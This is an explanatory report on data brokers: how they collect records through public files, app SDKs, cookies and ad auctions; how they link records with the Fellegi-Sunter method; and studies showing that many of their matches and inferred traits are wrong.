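# Data Brokers, Concentrated Data Ownership and the Transparency of Algorithmic Systems

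## What data brokers do and why the origin of data matters

A data broker is a business that collects and sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship, meaning people who have not knowingly dealt with it, for instance as customers. The trade is older than the commercial internet. In *Explaining data broker*, a guide for people who work in advertising, Rijo (2026) dates it to 1969, when Charles Ward founded a company in Conway, Arkansas, to build mailing lists for the Democratic Party. The company later took the name Acxiom and still sells audience data. Companies now use brokers' data to choose advertisements, spot fraud, price car insurance and vet tenants, and some of it goes to developers of AI models.

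A supermarket that records what its loyalty-card holders buy and sorts them into types of shopper is profiling people, perhaps in great detail, but it is not a data broker, because they are its own customers. They signed up for the card and know where to complain. Rijo draws the same line between such a business and a broker. A company that buys the supermarket's profiles, combines them with twenty other files and resells the result is a broker, even if its file on a given shopper holds little that the supermarket's did not, and the shopper has probably never heard of it.

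A supermarket that sells its customers' data is not a data broker under most of the American laws on the subject. Seven states have such laws, and their definitions differ. In *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage*, a comparison written for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, Francis (2026) notes that only New Jersey makes businesses register for selling their own customers' data to brokers.

California's definition of a data broker depends on whether the person meant to deal with the company. A company whose code runs inside another company's weather app can be a broker even though it takes data straight from the phone, because the phone's owner meant to deal with the weather app. Francis explains that under California's rules, a company is also a broker for any data it sells about its own customers that it gathered outside its dealings with them. That may be why the state's public list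 of brokers includes some household names. General Motors and T-Mobile USA are on the list, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026).

Few data brokers like the word "broker". Rijo lists the names they prefer, including "audience data provider" and "data collaboration platform". Reviglio (2022) reports in *The untamed and discreet role of data brokers in surveillance capitalism* that some still deny being brokers after registering as brokers with a government.

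### Kinds of broker and their customers

Most brokered data serves marketing. The usual product is a segment, a list of people or devices sold as sharing a trait, such as "likely new parents". When the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, studied nine brokers in 2014, it found that one had about 3,000 segments for nearly every consumer in the United States. Segments can be very personal. *California Brings New Enforcement Actions Against Data Brokers*, a bulletin from the law firm Baird Holm, summarises the state's case against Datamasters, which bought and resold lists of millions of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction, incontinence and other conditions for targeted advertising. Datamasters also offered "Senior Lists" and "Hispanic Lists", and lists based on people's political views and grocery shopping.

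Brokers also sell data that companies use to check identity and assess risk. A bank may want to know whether an online applicant is real, and an insurer may want to know how likely an applicant is to make a claim. LexisNexis, which is also in California's registry, is one of the companies that sell this data. American law has treated part of this business separately since the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers files that companies use to decide on credit, insurance or employment, but not marketing files. The data can come from unexpected sources. In 2024 it emerged that General Motors had sold its customers' driving data, without their consent, to two brokers, which used it to build risk scores for car insurers. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well brokers comply with California's privacy laws, reports that many customers then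 could not get cover or paid more for it because of the scores.

People-search sites sell individual profiles to anybody. For a small fee, the buyer gets a person's address and phone number and often the names of relatives, much of it from public records. Landlords and people looking for old friends use these sites, but so have people who set out to kill. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite several attacks on American political and legal figures in which the attacker had used profiles from such sites to track the victim.

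Location data come mostly from phone apps. A file may contain no names, only device identifiers, places and times, but a device that is at the same house every night can soon be linked to someone who lives there. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a week of data on visits to a Planned Parenthood clinic that sold for $160. They also describe a group of Colorado Catholics that bought app location data to look for gay clergy, and so exposed a priest in 2021.

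Business-contact brokers get less attention, perhaps because their product looks dull. They sell names, job titles, employers and work email addresses to salespeople and recruiters who want to contact strangers. Several appear in *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), an analysis of the state's registry by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. They include HubSpot, a sales software company that owns the contact database Clearbit, and Hunter, a service for finding work email addresses. Both reported collecting personal information and device identifiers.

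A single company may sell products in several of these categories, and the categories share customers. Besides advertisers, banks and insurers, the buyers include estate agents, charities, private investigators, police forces and government agencies. Much of this buying is for purposes few people would object to, such as identity checks or public health research. Developers of generative AI are more recent customers. *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 32 registered brokers that sell to them. Outsiders know little about what the developers do with the data.

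### How many brokers there are, and how much they earn

California's registry provides the best available count of data brokers, but the count is likely a minimum, because the registry covers only businesses that the state's law reaches and some of those may not have registered. It listed over 650 brokers on 6 October 2026, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which runs the registry. Four months earlier, CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported 581, then the highest number since the registry began in 2020. Some of the newly registered companies may already have been brokers. In May, the agency's head of enforcement, Michael Macko, told its board that he was "not convinced" every company that ought to register had done so, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers*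 (2026).

Revenue is much harder to estimate. Orion Market Research's *Data Broker Market to Reach $147.7 Billion by 2035* (2026) puts the market at $70.4 billion in 2025, while The Business Research Company's *Data Broker Global Market Report* puts it at $331.48 billion for the same year, nearly five times as much. The gap probably comes from how each defines the industry. Francis points out that if data brokerage means any buying and selling of data, it covers much of the economy, and that if it means only companies whose main business is reselling data, few remain. An analyst has to choose a definition between these extremes, then guess how much a company like General Motors earns from data as opposed to cars. Brokers publish little that would help. Any single number for the industry, including the projection of $462 billion by 2031 that Gueorguieva and colleagues repeat, should be treated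 as a rough indication that the sums are large.

### Two meanings of transparency

People who ask for a scoring or screening system to be transparent may want to know how the model computes its output, meaning which inputs it takes, how much each one counts, and how they are combined into a score. Or they may want to know where the inputs came from. A system's computation can be fully disclosed even when nobody involved can say anything about where its data came from.

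Suppose an insurer publishes its whole pricing formula, under which a year's premium is $800 plus $40 for each instance of hard braking per 100 miles. A driver whose file lists six instances per 100 miles pays 800 + 40 × 6 = $1,040. The formula is very easy to understand, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

The formula does not show where the six came from. The car's manufacturer may have recorded it and sold it to a broker, who sold it to the insurer. The driver's son may have had the car that month, or the broker may have confused the driver with someone of the same name. If the correct figure was two, the premium should have been $880, but studying the formula would not reveal the $160 mistake because the mistake is in the input. The driver needs to know who supplied the six and how they got it. Better tools for explaining complicated models would not help either, because they explain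 what a model does with its inputs without checking whether those inputs are correct.

The General Motors customers were in much the same position. According to Stanford HAI, the sales of their data came to light only after many owners had faced higher premiums or lost their policies. They could see what they were charged, but having an insurer's equations would not have helped them find the cause.

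Conversely, a hospital may know which clinic took every scan in its archive but not know how a neural network trained on those scans arrives at a diagnosis.

The origin of data matters even when the data predict well. An insurer can test hard-braking scores against actual claims to learn whether they are useful on average, and such tests are valuable because even data with a spotless history can be inaccurate. But average results give little information about whether a particular driver's file contains an error. Predictive power also doesn't make a sale lawful. In May 2026, Francis reports, California settled with General Motors for a civil penalty of $12.75 million. Regulators alleged that the company had sold driving and location data to brokers in breach of limits on how it could use them. A buyer who tested the data only for accuracy would not have found that problem.

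### What a provenance record contains

The missing information is called data provenance, the record of where data came from, how, when and on what legal basis a company collected them, and what anyone has done to them since. The record needs seven entries to be useful to a buyer, an auditor or the person the data describe.

| Entry | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| First collector | The business or public office that first obtained the data | Gives people somebody to question, and somewhere to send a correction |
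| Date | When the collection took place | An address or a salary from 2017 may no longer be true |
| Method | A form, a phone sensor, a court register, a copy of a web page, a prediction | A person's own answer, a measurement and a guess deserve different amounts of trust |
| Legal basis or consent | The ground for collecting, and the wording of any consent | Lets a buyer judge whether it may hold the data at all |
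| Each transfer | Seller, buyer and date, for every sale or licence | Lets a correction or deletion follow the data |
| Each transformation | Matching, merging, filling of gaps, scoring | Shows where an error may have entered |
| Permitted uses | What the person agreed to and what each contract allows | Data from a breakdown service may be off limits for setting insurance prices |

The first four entries describe a single event, so the first collector can record them once. Transfers and transformations are harder to record because each company that handles the data has to add its own part. If one company keeps no notes, the record is incomplete for everyone who buys the data later. Data from a public register may involve no consent because the law requires none. The collector should note this in the consent entry, since a blank could also mean that someone forgot to ask.

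Provenance records take clerical work, and they also create a privacy risk, because a full history of who has held a person's data is itself rather revealing personal data. This is a reason to attach the history to whole files where possible and to limit who can look up an individual's history, but hardly a reason to keep no history.

### Scattered data and closed data

Data brokers make it hard for outsiders to trace where data came from. They spread data widely and mostly do not disclose their sources, as Reviglio found. They also buy from each other. In the Federal Trade Commission's 2014 study, seven of the nine brokers supplied data to other brokers in the group. After a few such sales, the data's history may be split among several companies, so that even an honest broker under legal compulsion could produce only its own part.

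Brokers do not always seem sure where their data go. In their 2026 filings, 33 of them told California that they had sold data to or shared it with parties in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. After EPIC published the names, seven contacted the group to say that their filings were wrong. They may well have ticked the wrong box, but outsiders cannot check because the registry does not show which data went to which buyer.

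The other obstacle is the concentration of data in a few very large companies, such as Google and Facebook. Reviglio considers whether to count these companies as brokers and concludes that they work differently, because they gather most of their data from their own users. Those users know who first collected their data, and the company very likely has logs of what it collected and when. But researchers, regulators and rivals can generally examine those logs only as far as the company allows or the law compels.

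A duty to disclose may achieve little with a broker that never recorded where its data came from. The more pressing need there is to make companies keep such a record and pass it on with the data. A large owner probably has the record, and the dispute is over who may inspect it. The two problems also occur together in practice. Facebook has had partnerships with the broker Datalogix, and Reviglio notes that many of Facebook's advertisers have relied on brokers' profiles to reach people on the platform. An advertisement there can therefore depend on data with no recorded origin and on a delivery system that outsiders cannot examine.

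## How brokers collect records and join them into profiles

Data brokers do not deal with the people in their files, so they have to get records from other organisations or from code that runs inside other companies' websites and apps. None of the nine brokers that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied in 2014 collected data directly from consumers. The FTC had ordered the companies to answer its questions, and the study, though old, is still one of the fullest accounts of where brokers' data come from. Newer evidence comes mostly from regulators' complaints and from researchers who have monitored the data sent from browsers and phones.

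### The sources

American governments hold a great deal of information about individuals that anyone can look up or buy. County offices keep deeds, mortgages and property tax assessments. Courts keep records of divorces, bankruptcies and criminal cases, and licensing agencies keep records of doctors, pilots and hunters. Voter rolls typically show a name, address, date of birth and party. The Postal Service supplies changes of address, and the Social Security Administration supplies a file of people who have died. Some of the nine brokers bought such records from other brokers, nearly 25 in all, instead of collecting them from local offices. Some of those sellers hire people to visit the offices. At the time of the study, at least 22 states prohibited the commercial use of voter rolls, and a federal act limited the disclosure of driving records to purposes such as insurance and fraud detection.

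Retailers and catalogue companies sell records of what individuals bought. A record can show the type of item, the price, the date and the means of payment, and the FTC's examples range from toothpaste to products for orthopaedic conditions. A shop can link a purchase to a name only if the customer supplies one, which a loyalty card does every time. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC's Data Broker Report Brings New Facts to Light* concludes that records of most purchases made with a credit, debit or loyalty card can end up for sale. One supplier to the nine brokers had the purchase histories of 190 million people from more than 2,600 merchants. Another collected what people had written about themselves in surveys, warranty cards and competition entries, and sorted 240 million people into 1,000 categories of interest. People who filled in a warranty card may not have realised that their answers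 would be used for marketing.

Many mobile apps contain software development kits (SDKs), which are packages of code from other companies that show advertisements, report crashes or count users. An SDK runs inside the app, so if the user lets the app read the phone's location, the SDK can usually read it too and send it to the company that made the SDK. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, point out that users generally cannot see this happen. They cite a 2018 study in which 88.4% of apps contained a tracker owned by Google's parent company and 42.6% contained one owned by Facebook.

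*Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), a California Privacy Protection Agency advisory for brokers, describes a hypothetical company whose software development kit (SDK) records where people go and links those places to shops within 500 feet. The company sells the shops the names and contact details of people who have been nearby, presumably including those who only walked past.

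Other brokers buy location data from suppliers. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Gravy Analytics, the company claimed to process over 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. Each signal contained a latitude, a longitude, a time and a mobile advertising ID, a code that the phone's operating system assigns so that advertisers can recognise the phone. In its documentation, the company asked for coordinates to at least five decimal places, or about one metre. Such data would be accurate enough to pick out a house or a clinic. The FTC took it to be precise enough to show which room somebody was in, but that seems doubtful because a phone's estimate of its position is often wrong by several metres, particularly indoors.

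On the web, the usual tracking tool is the cookie, a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads on the next visit. Browsers are supposed to let only the domain that set a cookie read it. But an ordinary page loads material from tens or hundreds of other domains, each of which can set its own cookie. A tracking company with code on 10,000 sites can therefore recognise the same browser on all of them.

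Two trackers can also combine their records through cookie syncing. The first tracker makes the browser request an address on the second tracker's server that contains the first tracker's ID for the browser. The second tracker reads the ID, finds its own cookie in the same request, and notes that the two IDs belong to one browser. From then on, the companies can swap records without involving the browser. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite an estimate that 53 firms observe more than 91% of users' browsing.

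Some trackers read what people type. In *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026) studied 105 American websites that offer health insurance quotes and sell the details of people who enquire, known as leads. They filled in the forms as invented people and recorded where the data went. At least one outside company received the name on 86% of the sites and the email address on 80%. The most common recipients were services that keep proof of people's consent to marketing calls. On 59 sites, one such service captured email addresses, phone numbers and health conditions before visitors submitted the form, so it collected data even from people who never did. About 70% of the sites also leaked data through poor design, by putting visitors' details into web addresses that the browser then passed to advertising and analytics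 companies.

### Advertising auctions

Much of the advertising in apps and on websites is sold through automated auctions that take a fraction of a second. When somebody opens a page with an empty ad slot, the publisher's technical agent offers it to an exchange. The exchange sends a message called a bid request to companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. The message can include the address of the page, the model of the device, the user's year of birth, gender and interests, a postcode or exact coordinates, and one or more IDs.

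Bidders use the information in the bid request to decide what the slot is worth to them. They also look the user up in other data, some of it from brokers, because a bidder that knows more about a person can better judge when to outbid its rivals. The highest bidder shows its advertisement, but the losing bidders also received the request. FTC staff note that each request may go to dozens of bidders and that few, if any, technical controls stop the losers from keeping the data.

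According to the FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint*, Mobilewalla, a data broker in Georgia, bid in advertising auctions for its clients and stored the bid requests even when it lost, although the exchanges' terms forbade this. The company estimated that between January 2018 and June 2020 it collected over two billion distinct advertising IDs, and that about 60% of its consumer data came from auctions. The number of people must be smaller, since one person can own several devices and reset the ID on each, but few of them are likely to have heard of Mobilewalla. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that websites and auction companies would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to give people the information that European data protection law requires.

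### Purchases from other brokers

In the 2014 study, most of the data that brokers bought from companies came from other brokers. They bought records of new telephone accounts, car sales and car repairs, for example. Brokers also buy the same kind of information from several sources, and one of the nine brokers studied obtained people's contact details from 20.

Brokers often receive more data than they want, because some sellers offer only a fixed set of fields and a broker that needs one field has to take the rest. The FTC found that brokers may use the extra fields to match one record with another.

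### Joining the records

A property deed contains a name and a postal address, a loyalty-card file may contain an email address, and a record from an app may contain only an advertising ID. Identity resolution means deciding which of these records belong to the same person. Statisticians worked on this problem long before online advertising existed, and they use identity resolution for tasks such as counting populations and war deaths. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, describe four stages: standardising the fields, sorting records into groups, comparing the records within each group, and merging the ones that match.

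Standardising puts each piece of information into its own field, in a consistent format. "4 Oak St., Apt 2" and "Flat 2, 4 Oak Street" should come out the same. For an email address, this mostly means removing spaces and changing capitals to lowercase.

Sorting records into groups, or blocking, saves time. There are a trillion possible pairs between two files of a million records each, so the software compares only records that share details such as sex and year of birth. But a record with a mistyped year of birth will be in the wrong group, and the software will never compare it with the other file's record for the same person.

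The simplest comparison is an exact match on an email address or phone number. Companies often exchange these in hashed form. A hash function turns text into a string of letters and numbers, and the same text always produces the same string. Two companies that hash email addresses in the same way can therefore find the customers they have in common without showing each other the addresses. They have to standardise the addresses first, because a single capital letter in one copy would give a completely different string. Hashing does not make a file anonymous, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and see which strings also appear in the file.

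Exact matching works badly on names and postal addresses, which people misspell, abbreviate and change. Binette and Steorts cite a Georgia law that required voter registrations to match official records exactly, so a typing error could put someone's registration on hold. When records share no reliable field, brokers need a way to weigh partial matches.

### The Fellegi-Sunter rule

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, published the standard method in 1969. According to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016), it is still widely in use. The method needs two numbers for each field:

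- m is the chance that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house, change their names and make typing errors.
- u is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to two different people. It is high for sex, low for surname and extremely low for email address.

*Assessing the accuracy of record linkages with Markov chain based Monte Carlo* (2019) explains that m is the share of matched pairs in which a field agrees, and u is the share of non-matched pairs in which it agrees. An analyst can estimate both from a file in which the true matches are already known.

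The method starts with the odds that two records match, estimated before comparing any fields. It multiplies those odds by m/u for each field that agrees and by (1 − m)/(1 − u) for each field that disagrees.

Suppose, for illustration, that two files each cover the same million people, with one record per person. Each record in the first file matches exactly one of the million records in the second, so the odds that a random pair is a match are about one in a million. One pair has the same surname and year of birth but different postcodes.

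| Evidence | m | u | Multiplies the odds by | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.000001 |
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.95/0.001 = 950 | 0.00095 |
| Year of birth agrees | 0.97 | 0.0125 | 0.97/0.0125 = 77.6 | 0.0737 |
| Postcode disagrees | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.20/0.999 ≈ 0.2 | 0.0148 |

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of a match, 0.0148/1.0148, or about 1.5%. The probability is low even though two of the three fields agree, because in a file of a million people, about 12 others would share both the surname and the year of birth by chance (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0125 = 12.5). The different postcodes make it more likely that the record belongs to one of them.

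If both records also contain the same email hash, for which m is 0.6 and u is 0.000001, the odds of a match rise by a factor of 600,000, to roughly 8,900 to one. The probability of a match is then above 99.9%.

Fellegi and Sunter's method then uses two cut-offs, treating pairs that score above the upper one as matches, pairs below the lower one as non-matches, and the rest as undecided. The analyst chooses the acceptable error rates, and the method sets the cut-offs that leave the fewest pairs undecided at those rates. A census office can have clerks review the undecided pairs, but this would be expensive for a broker with hundreds of millions of records.

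### Why persistent identifiers are valuable, and how they merge people

A persistent identifier, such as an email address, a phone number or an advertising ID, stays the same over time and across different files. In the example, the email hash raised the odds of a match about eight times as much as the surname and year of birth together. Different email hashes lower the odds only modestly, multiplying them by about 0.4, because many people have more than one email address.

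Brokers therefore buy tables that link one identifier to another. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla bought phone numbers and hashed email addresses, each linked to advertising IDs. With such a table, a broker can attach an auction record, which contains no name, to a named person's profile.

However, a broker can wrongly merge the records of two people who share an identifier. Take a married couple with the same surname, postcode and email account, but different years of birth. With the numbers from the example, the odds that their two records describe one person start at one in a million. The surname multiplies the odds by 950, the postcode by 800 and the different years of birth by 0.03/0.9875, or about 0.03, which gives a probability of about 2%. The shared email then multiplies the odds by 600,000 and raises the probability above 99.9%, so a broker that relied on this calculation would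 merge the couple's records.

The method goes wrong here because it uses too low a value for u, the chance that two different people's records agree on a field. One in a million may be right for two strangers sharing an email address, but a married couple is far more likely to share one. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each agreement is separate evidence, but the couple's surname, postcode and email all agree because they are married and live together.

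Comparing first names would usually separate a husband and wife, but may not separate a father and son. Binette and Steorts print an extract from North Carolina's public voter register that includes two men with the same name, one Jr and one Sr, aged 26 and 55. A broker whose file had no suffixes or dates of birth would have little reason to keep them apart. The extract also lists two women with the same full name and age at different addresses, who may well be one woman who moved.

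A single wrong match can add many errors to a profile, because each record may already be part of a larger profile and the broker combines everything. If a broker mistakenly matches a husband's record with his wife's, for example, his profile could include her purchases and the places her phone has been. In the final stage, the broker reduces the combined records to one. The FTC found that when two sources disagree about a fact, some brokers keep the version from the source they trust more.

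A single profile for a couple may be good enough for selling them a sofa, but not for a landlord who wants to know whether one of them has ever been evicted. Some companies build their databases around households. CIMM (2022), an industry group concerned with audience measurement, found that some providers start with a postal address and attach devices and people to it, while others start with a device or an email address and build up from there.

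### Enrichment

Brokers also use identity resolution to add data to their clients' existing files, a service called enrichment. The client uploads its customer file, and the broker matches each customer to a profile and returns the file with extra fields. Rapleaf, one of the brokers in the 2014 study, took lists of email addresses and added each owner's age, gender, marital status and up to thirty other details.

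A more recent example is SalesIntel, a Virginia company that sells business contacts. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2026), which penalised the company for failing to register as a data broker, SalesIntel offered more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile phone numbers. One of its services "cleans" a client's customer database by checking the existing entries and adding personal information to them. SalesIntel advertised that every contact came with an email address, direct mobile number, job title, seniority level and place in the employer's organisation chart. A person who gave a supplier only a work email address, perhaps to download a brochure, could then get a sales call on a mobile phone.

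Two other SalesIntel products do not require the client to have the person's details already. VisitorIntel identifies organisations that have visited a client's website and supplies contact details for someone to approach at those organisations. Signal360 infers events such as job changes from people's activities and online behaviour. Clients can use it to follow "champions" (contacts who favour the client's product) when they move to a new employer.

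Some of the brokers in the FTC's study also obtained data from the shops and financial companies they served. They combined this data, removed identifying details, and used it in products for other clients.

A client may not be able to tell whether the added fields are right. Vekaria and colleagues bought nearly 400 leads from three companies. One of the companies, QuoteWizard, supplied each person's height and weight although its form asked for neither. About 80% of its leads had the same values, 65 inches and 175 pounds. One of these leads described a person the researchers had invented, with a height of 70 inches and a weight of 165 pounds. Everything else in that lead was correct. The researchers suggest that QuoteWizard either bought the figures from another broker or filled in placeholders. The repetition makes placeholders more likely. An insurer that received only this record would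 have no obvious reason to doubt the height and weight, since they are plausible and the name and address are correct.

### How often the matches are right

Companies that match records tend to advertise a match rate, which is the proportion of records they could recognise. It does not show how many records they linked to the right person, and a company could reach 100% by linking every record to somebody at random. LiveRamp, a large identity resolution company, announced a match rate of 99.5% in 2026 for records with full personal details and a complete address. Gravy Analytics' claim that it recognised 60% of one company's customers also does not show how many it identified correctly.

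Advertisers use IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to work out which household owns a particular television. To measure how accurate these links are, a researcher needs a set of links known to be true. Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) got one from a television streaming service and two internet providers, which know which household has which IP address. Truthset, a company that checks data quality, trained and tested a model on a random sample of the providers' subscriber records, then used it to estimate the accuracy of 938 million links between IP addresses and postal addresses from six large data companies.

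On average, 13% of the links were right, ranging from 4% for the worst company to 18% for the best. Links between IP addresses and email addresses were right 16% of the time, ranging from 7% to 30%. For one household, the data listed 11 IP addresses, nine of them wrong.

Truthset's other numbers make these low figures believable. The internet providers' records showed an average of 1.2 IP addresses per household over the study period. The six companies' data covered 164 million postal addresses, so there should be roughly 197 million true links between IP addresses and postal addresses. Even if the companies had found every one, only about 21% of their 938 million links could be right.

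Links between email addresses and postal addresses are often wrong. According to MediaPost's *The Match Game*, Truthset and CIMM examined 3.9 billion hashed email addresses and found that the links were right 51% of the time, with results for individual companies ranging from 32% to 69%. The estimate in Truthset's 2026 report is also 51%.

Truthset, which sells tools for checking data, has an interest in these results. So does Adstra, an identity resolution company whose own study found that attempts to reach the right television by IP address fail about three times in four. Both companies gain if advertisers spend more on verification, according to PPC Land's *IP based CTV targeting fails 3 in 4 times Adstra study finds*. Their estimates of the accuracy of IP matching differ, but both are well below half.

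Errors also build up when a broker chains several matches. Truthset's chief executive, Scott McKinley, told Digiday that attaching a trait to a television takes three or four matches, each with an error rate of probably at least 50%. If the errors are independent, at most one television in eight has the right person's data after three matches, and at most one in sixteen after four. An advertiser loses less than this suggests, because some wrongly chosen households may want the product anyway.

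Brokers that check identities often have a full date of birth or a Social Security number, so their matches are probably much better than these. Advertisers have mostly had to trust that matches are accurate, because few companies other than internet and television providers know for certain which household an IP address belongs to. Truthset argues that buyers have therefore compared sellers on file size and price.

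## How brokers infer traits and how often they are wrong

Even if a broker matched every record to the right person, it would lack much of what its clients want to know, such as who is about to move house or change jobs. Brokers fill the gap with inferred traits, which they predict from other data about a person instead of observing. Inferred and observed traits often end up in the same profile, and Gueorguieva and colleagues note that brokers combine the two into scores for individual consumers.

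### How a prediction becomes a segment

Brokers treat their exact methods as trade secrets, but the general approach is simple. Suppose a broker wants to sell a list of people who are likely to move house soon. It starts with a small group, perhaps 10,000 people, who said in a survey whether they expected to move. It looks them up in its files and trains a statistical model on their other attributes to find how those who expected to move differ from the rest. They may be younger, for instance, or have visited more property websites. The broker then runs the model on the millions of people who never took the survey and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to move. It chooses a cut-off and puts everyone who scores above it in the segment "likely movers".

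A broker may also use a rule of thumb instead of a model. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) gives the example of a broker that labels people female because they visit make-up websites, or older because they visit retirement websites. Such rules will mislabel some visitors, such as men buying presents or people in their forties looking for a home for a parent.

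A segment contains less information than the scores behind it. Two people who scored 0.51 and 0.98 may both appear as "likely movers". Brokers also mark only the people they believe have a trait, so, as Neumann and colleagues point out, a buyer cannot tell whether a person missing from a sports segment dislikes sport or is unknown to the broker.

Some errors come from how people's answers are recorded rather than from prediction. Vekaria and colleagues found that some insurance lead forms asked people to choose a range, but the records for sale gave only the top of that range as the person's answer.

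### Why sellers prefer large segments

The cut-off determines a segment's size and its hit rate, which is the share of people in the segment who have the trait. In the invented example below, a broker has files on a million people, of whom 100,000 will move, and charges 2 cents a record. Experian, a large credit bureau and data broker, used to charge from under a cent to over 20 cents a record, according to *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, 2022).

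| Cut-off | People in segment | Real movers among them | Hit rate | Seller's income | Buyer's cost per real mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 14,000 | 70% | $400 | 2.9 cents |
| Medium | 160,000 | 70,000 | 44% | $3,200 | 4.6 cents |
| Low | 400,000 | 92,000 | 23% | $8,000 | 8.7 cents |

The seller earns 20 times as much with the low cut-off as with the high one, although most of the extra people are not moving. Some buyers also want a large segment, since 14,000 movers may be too few for a national campaign. But buyers normally know a segment's size and price, not its hit rate, so a seller with a strict cut-off may look as if it has less data.

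Online segments create a similar incentive. Rijo explains that sellers have traditionally charged a fixed sum per thousand advertisements shown. The Trade Desk, a large platform for buying advertisements, replaced these quoted prices in September 2025, and in one of its two buying modes it now charges a percentage of the advertisement's cost. Either way, the charge for the data grows with the number of advertisements.

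The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers* quotes Scott McKinley of Truthset, who says that brokers have "scale targets" and put people in more categories than they should. In the same article, former advertising executive Arielle Garcia recalls one person who was listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic donor. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) reports that a researcher who requested their own data from brokers received files with several age ranges or contradictory interests. Family members sharing a device may explain some of these errors, but a broker that can sell the same person under two labels also has little reason to remove one.

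### Early tests of online segments

Testing a segment requires an independent source for people's real traits. For the 2019 paper, Neumann and colleagues used Pureprofile, a company that pays people to answer surveys. In late 2016 they compared survey answers from its members in four English-speaking countries with the labels that 19 brokers had attached to those members' cookies. The last column of the table shows roughly how accurate a buyer would be if they picked people at random.

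| Segment | Brokers tested | Average hit rate | Share of population with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–54 | 11 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Men | 14 | 42.3% | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 6 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 9 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 10 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sport | 14 | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 72.8% | 56% |

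The interest segments have the highest hit rates, but most people like sport or travel anyway. The gain for fitness is probably smaller than it looks, because the 48% is the share of Australians who exercise enough to benefit their health, whereas panel members only had to be interested in reading about fitness.

The results for men are surprisingly bad, with individual brokers' accuracy ranging from 25.7% to 62.7%. Shared computers may explain part of this, since average accuracy was 37.2% in households with children and 51.4% in households without. The panel may also have contained more women than men, in which case random picks would also have been right less than 50% of the time. For men aged 25–54, most brokers could offer only ages 25–44, so the 26.5% benchmark is probably too high. The table is therefore good evidence that the segments were weak, but not that they were worse than chance.

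Advertisers usually buy segments through platforms that also choose the websites. In a separate test, the researchers asked six such platforms to show a charity's advertisement to Australian men aged 25–54. On average, 59% of the advertisements reached that group, ranging from 40% to 72% across platforms. The average was more than twice the rate expected by chance, but the test cannot separate the effect of brokers' data from that of website choice.

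Rare traits are harder to find. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, tested five American segments of "IT decision-makers", people who help choose or buy their employer's technology. They surveyed 1,249 people from the segments and 600 random visitors to the same group of websites and apps. Of the random visitors, 16% had some say in buying IT. The figure was 9% to 11% in the three segments based on statistical prediction. It was 16.1% and 18.2% in the two segments based on lists of named professionals, which was not a statistically significant difference from random visitors. At least half of the people in every segment said they were not employed at the time, though many were probably retired. Some people may have answered carelessly because they had to complete the survey to unlock an article or other content, but this applied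 to the random visitors too.

### What Facebook's advertising tools revealed

Cookies are a poor guide to a person's traits, but brokers with names and addresses might infer them more accurately. *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) tested traits that Facebook obtained from brokers including Acxiom, Experian and Datalogix. Facebook let advertisers target users by these traits until October 2018, but did not show the traits to users. The researchers bought a separate advertisement for each of 507 traits and targeted it at the volunteers to whom brokers had assigned that trait. A browser extension recorded the advertisements each volunteer received, revealing the traits assigned to them. The volunteers then rated the traits for accuracy.

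The 183 American volunteers who finished rated 1,432 traits. They called 40.5% of them "not at all accurate" and 40.6% "completely accurate". For traits that Facebook had worked out itself, the figures were 25.3% and 51.7%. The share of entirely wrong traits also depended on the subject:

| Type of trait | "Not at all accurate" |
|---|---|
| Purchases | 26.1% |
| Income and wealth | 47.2% |
| Investments | 56.0% |
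| Cars | 60.7% |
| Size or industry of employer | 66.7% |

Data on purchases may be more accurate because shops record them directly. Old data explain only some of the errors, as volunteers thought that 24% of the traits they had not rated completely accurate would have been more accurate in the past. Brokers listed one unemployed student as a top executive, and over 90% of the volunteers with any broker traits had at least one that was entirely wrong. For the typical volunteer, about 40% of the traits were entirely wrong.

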